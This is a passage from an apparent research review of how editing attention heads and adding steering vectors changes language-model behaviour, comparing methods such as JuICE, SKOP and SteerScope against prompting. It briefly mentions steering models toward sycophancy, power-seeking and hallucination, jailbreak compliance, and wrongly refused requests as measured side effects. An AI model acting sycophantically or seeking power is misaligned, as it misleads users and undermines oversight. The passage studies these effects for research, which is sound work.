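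| Head removed | False answer, one sentence | False answer, paragraph | Stored answer, one sentence | Stored answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

All four would be memory heads by Jin and colleagues' reasoning, since removing them makes the model more likely to give the answer in the prompt. But when the prompt contains a paragraph of evidence, removing either of the last two has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads contribute to both memory and context, depending on the input.

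General damage to the model could explain part of this. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the stored answer has a probability of only about 0.03, so almost any disturbance can raise it, and zeroing nearly any layer's attention or feed-forward component raised it. General damage should spread the probability lost by the false answer over many words, but removing either of the two heads that reversed gave the stored answer about half of it. This is better evidence of a change in role than the rise alone, though later layers responding to the removal could still cause the effect.

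Edits that help separately can also interfere with each other when combined. Li and colleagues ranked edits by how much each one alone raised the probability of the stored answer. The best edit raised it from 0.03 to 0.12, and the top three together raised it to 0.24, but the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

They explain this using a two-layer transformer simple enough for proofs. A head in the first layer records which token came before each position, and a head in the second layer uses that record to copy from the prompt. The second head can also recall stored facts. When the copied answer outweighs the recalled fact, both heads look like context heads. But once the first head is removed, the second can only recall the fact. Removing both therefore leaves the model without the stored fact that the edit was meant to bring out.

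Their own method, JuICE, is designed to avoid this. It selects heads that help in every type of conflict and in prompts with no conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of the recordings. An early edit therefore can't change what the method adds later, but the second run takes extra computation. The table gives the percentage of questions answered with the correct stored fact, averaged over six kinds of fact.

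| Model and method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no edit | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2, no edit | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2, PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

The first column measures a side effect, because it involves no conflict to resolve. PH3 lowered Gemma's accuracy there by 17 points, and on questions about who wrote a book, from 73.0% to 33.3%. Llama 2 lost only two points, and Llama 3 gained two.

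Anyone who prunes or boosts such heads should therefore test the edits on several kinds of conflict and on prompts without conflict. Even JuICE's good results cover only short factual answers. Ignoring a paragraph of evidence also counts as a success in those results, but it would be a serious fault if the evidence were true and the model's memory were out of date.

Rewording a question can also change how often a model relies on memory instead of context. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on conflicts between the two and found changes of up to 95 percentage points. The study edited no heads, but its results imply that an edit tuned on one wording may be too strong or too weak for another.

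### Steering vectors that move attention

An edit can also take attention away from important tokens without being designed to change attention. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to bring out a behaviour. They usually calculate it as the average difference between activity on examples with the behaviour and examples without it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering vectors added to heads' queries. With $r$ for the vector and $\lambda$ for its strength, the score of token $j$ changes by

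$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This change varies between tokens because their keys differ, so some tokens gain attention and others lose it. A change that was the same for every token would cancel in the softmax. In the toy head that predicts "Ruiz", adding $(-1, 0, 1, 0)$ to the query lowers the score of "Ruiz" from 3 to 1.5 and raises the score of "met" from 1 to 2. The attention weight on "Ruiz" falls from 0.81 to 0.32.

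Their method, SKOP, removes the part of the vector that causes such shifts. In the toy head, the keys of "Ruiz" and "met" differ by $(3, 0, -2, 0)$. Removing the vector's component along that direction leaves about $(0.15, 0, 0.23, 0)$. The remaining vector raises both scores by 0.23, so the gap between them doesn't change, and the weight on "Ruiz" is 0.82.

In a real model, SKOP uses 4,000 ordinary examples to find each head's focus tokens, the smallest set that receives 80% of its attention. It then finds the main directions in which the focus tokens' keys differ from other tokens' keys, and removes those directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads most at risk. Attention can still move among the focus tokens, and Luo and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining steering effect comes from this movement.

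The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first row is a behaviour the edits were meant to strengthen, and the other rows are abilities they were meant to preserve, averaged over four steering tasks.

| Test | No steering | Ordinary query steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, informative answers | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
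| Common sense | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| School mathematics | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

Ordinary steering lowered the four ability scores from an average of 59.6 to 26.6, and SKOP brought the average back to 55.5, recovering about seven-eighths of the loss. The loss was large partly because Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength that maximised each target behaviour.

The steered model's mistakes are consistent with it losing track of details in the prompt. Luo and colleagues steered the model toward power-seeking while it worked on 100 math problems. In 11 of them, it wrongly claimed that information was missing. One problem stated that a pizza delivery cost $15, and the model replied that the cost was not provided. The unsteered model never made this mistake, and the model with SKOP made it once.

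To test the cause more directly, they split each steering vector in the riskiest heads into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes. The kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss in ability, while the removed part produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss. This is good evidence that moving attention away from the focus tokens causes much of the damage and contributes little to the intended effect.

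The damage to retrieval grew with prompt length. When Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks, it still found at least 99% of needles in 1,000-token texts. At 16,000 tokens, it found 72.6%, compared with 97.8% without steering and 88.2% with SKOP. This test covers only one model and one formatting task, but it shows that tests on short prompts could miss a serious loss of retrieval.

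### Do narrower edits cost less?

If broad edits disturb unrelated functions, editing fewer components should do less harm. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues tested this in *Steering at the Source* (2026) with six traits, such as humour and sycophancy. They found three heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and three in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, that contributed strongly to all six traits, and named them style modulation heads.

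They then added steering vectors at different places in the network and at different strengths, and another model scored each answer for the trait and for coherence. They compared the average trait scores they could reach with coherence of at least 80 out of 100. For humour in Qwen, the score was 60.7 when they steered the three heads, 28.9 when they steered the whole attention layer's output, and 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the feed-forward network.

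Each model had 12 comparisons, one for strengthening and one for suppressing each of the six traits. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 comparisons in Qwen and nine in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were attempts to strengthen harmful traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after the attention layer scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for steering the three heads. Steering the residual stream also sometimes did less damage to general knowledge and instruction following when strengthening harmful traits.

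These results depend on measuring coherence directly, because a model can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. For five of the six traits, scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the model's written answers were incoherent.

Editing a few heads can do more harm than editing many, so choosing the right heads matters more than choosing few. When Luo and colleagues steered only the riskiest 20% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on two ability tests fell from 72.9 to 43.8. Steering only the other 80% lowered it to 56.6 and improved truthfulness more.

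Small sets of heads may also be harder to find in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found style modulation heads in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, instead of in one layer.

The effects also depend on the kind of edit. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that removing selected heads made a model comply with fewer jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and mostly preserved its behaviour on harmless requests. Scaling heads' outputs or biasing their attention had weak and inconsistent effects, even in heads whose removal mattered. The side effects of a mild edit may therefore be hard to predict from those of a full removal.

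### Eleven side effects compared with prompting

A steering method is worth its side effects only if it works better than prompting the model. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues introduced SteerScope, a set of tests that makes this comparison, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods of making answers express a given concept, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

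The evaluation covered eleven side effects. Two measures check whether answers are fluent and whether they still address the request. Five cover instruction following, language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. The other four are two measures of social bias, the success rate of jailbreaks, and the rate of wrongly refused requests. The combined score is the average loss across all eleven, after dividing each loss by its measure's full range. A score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

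Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. For example, A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt, was tested on 50 concepts in the smaller model. It raised concept expression by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it lowered the answers' relevance to the request by 0.48, also on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

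The combined score weights all eleven measures equally, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in over 99.8% of them for both models. When the weights were concentrated on only a few measures, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might prefer another method.

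Side effects also grew outside English. HyperSteer, which generates vectors from a written description, expressed concepts as strongly with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as with English ones, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72. In the smaller model, the loss was larger outside English for 11 of 13 methods.

SteerScope tests activation steering in general, not head edits alone. Many of its methods change the residual stream at a single layer, the kind of edit that did poorly in Izawa and colleagues' comparison. It lists ITI, which adds vectors to the outputs of heads, but doesn't test it. Well-chosen head edits might therefore do better against prompting, but SteerScope can't show whether they do.

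### How much is known about head edits

For short answers, the risk of side effects depends heavily on the edit. V-Steer's edits to selected heads almost never made the output collapse, and JuICE did little or no harm on questions without a conflict. PH3 badly damaged Gemma's recall, and ordinary query steering more than halved Llama's average ability score. Researchers have measured effects on factual recall, short reasoning problems, needle retrieval, fluency and coherence. In work on heads, they have studied bias and wrongly refused requests less.

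The evidence has a larger gap on long answers. SteerScope caps answers at 128 to 1,024 tokens, depending on the test. If an edit had a 0.1% chance of derailing the text at each token, independently of the other tokens, it would derail 12% of 128-token answers, 64% of 1,024-token answers and 99% of 5,000-token answers. A test on short answers could make this edit look fairly safe.

Another gap in the evidence is how edits with different aims interact. Li and colleagues found that ten edits together did worse than the best three, but all ten had the same aim. Someone might want to steer a model's tone, its use of a document and how closely it follows the system prompt at once, and testing each edit alone would not show their combined effect. Most of the detailed measurements also come from models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current models.

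A sufficient test would compare the edited model with the original at several edit strengths, using the model people will actually run. The table lists the other requirements.

| Check | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A plain prompt with the same aim | the edit costs more than asking |
| The same edit on random heads in the same layers | the damage has little to do with which heads were chosen |
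| Prompts where the edit should change nothing | lost facts, as with PH3 in Gemma |
| Problems and long texts that depend on exact details | attention moved away from needed tokens |
| Written answers scored for coherence | a collapse that multiple-choice tests miss |
| Several wordings and languages | an edit that works only on prompts like those used to tune it |
| Answers of several thousand tokens | errors that build up |
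| All planned edits together | edits that cancel or amplify each other |
| Bias, refusals and jailbreaks | weakened safeguards |

The unedited model also has to do well on each ability test, or a floor effect like the one in Huang's test with sums could hide damage from the edit.
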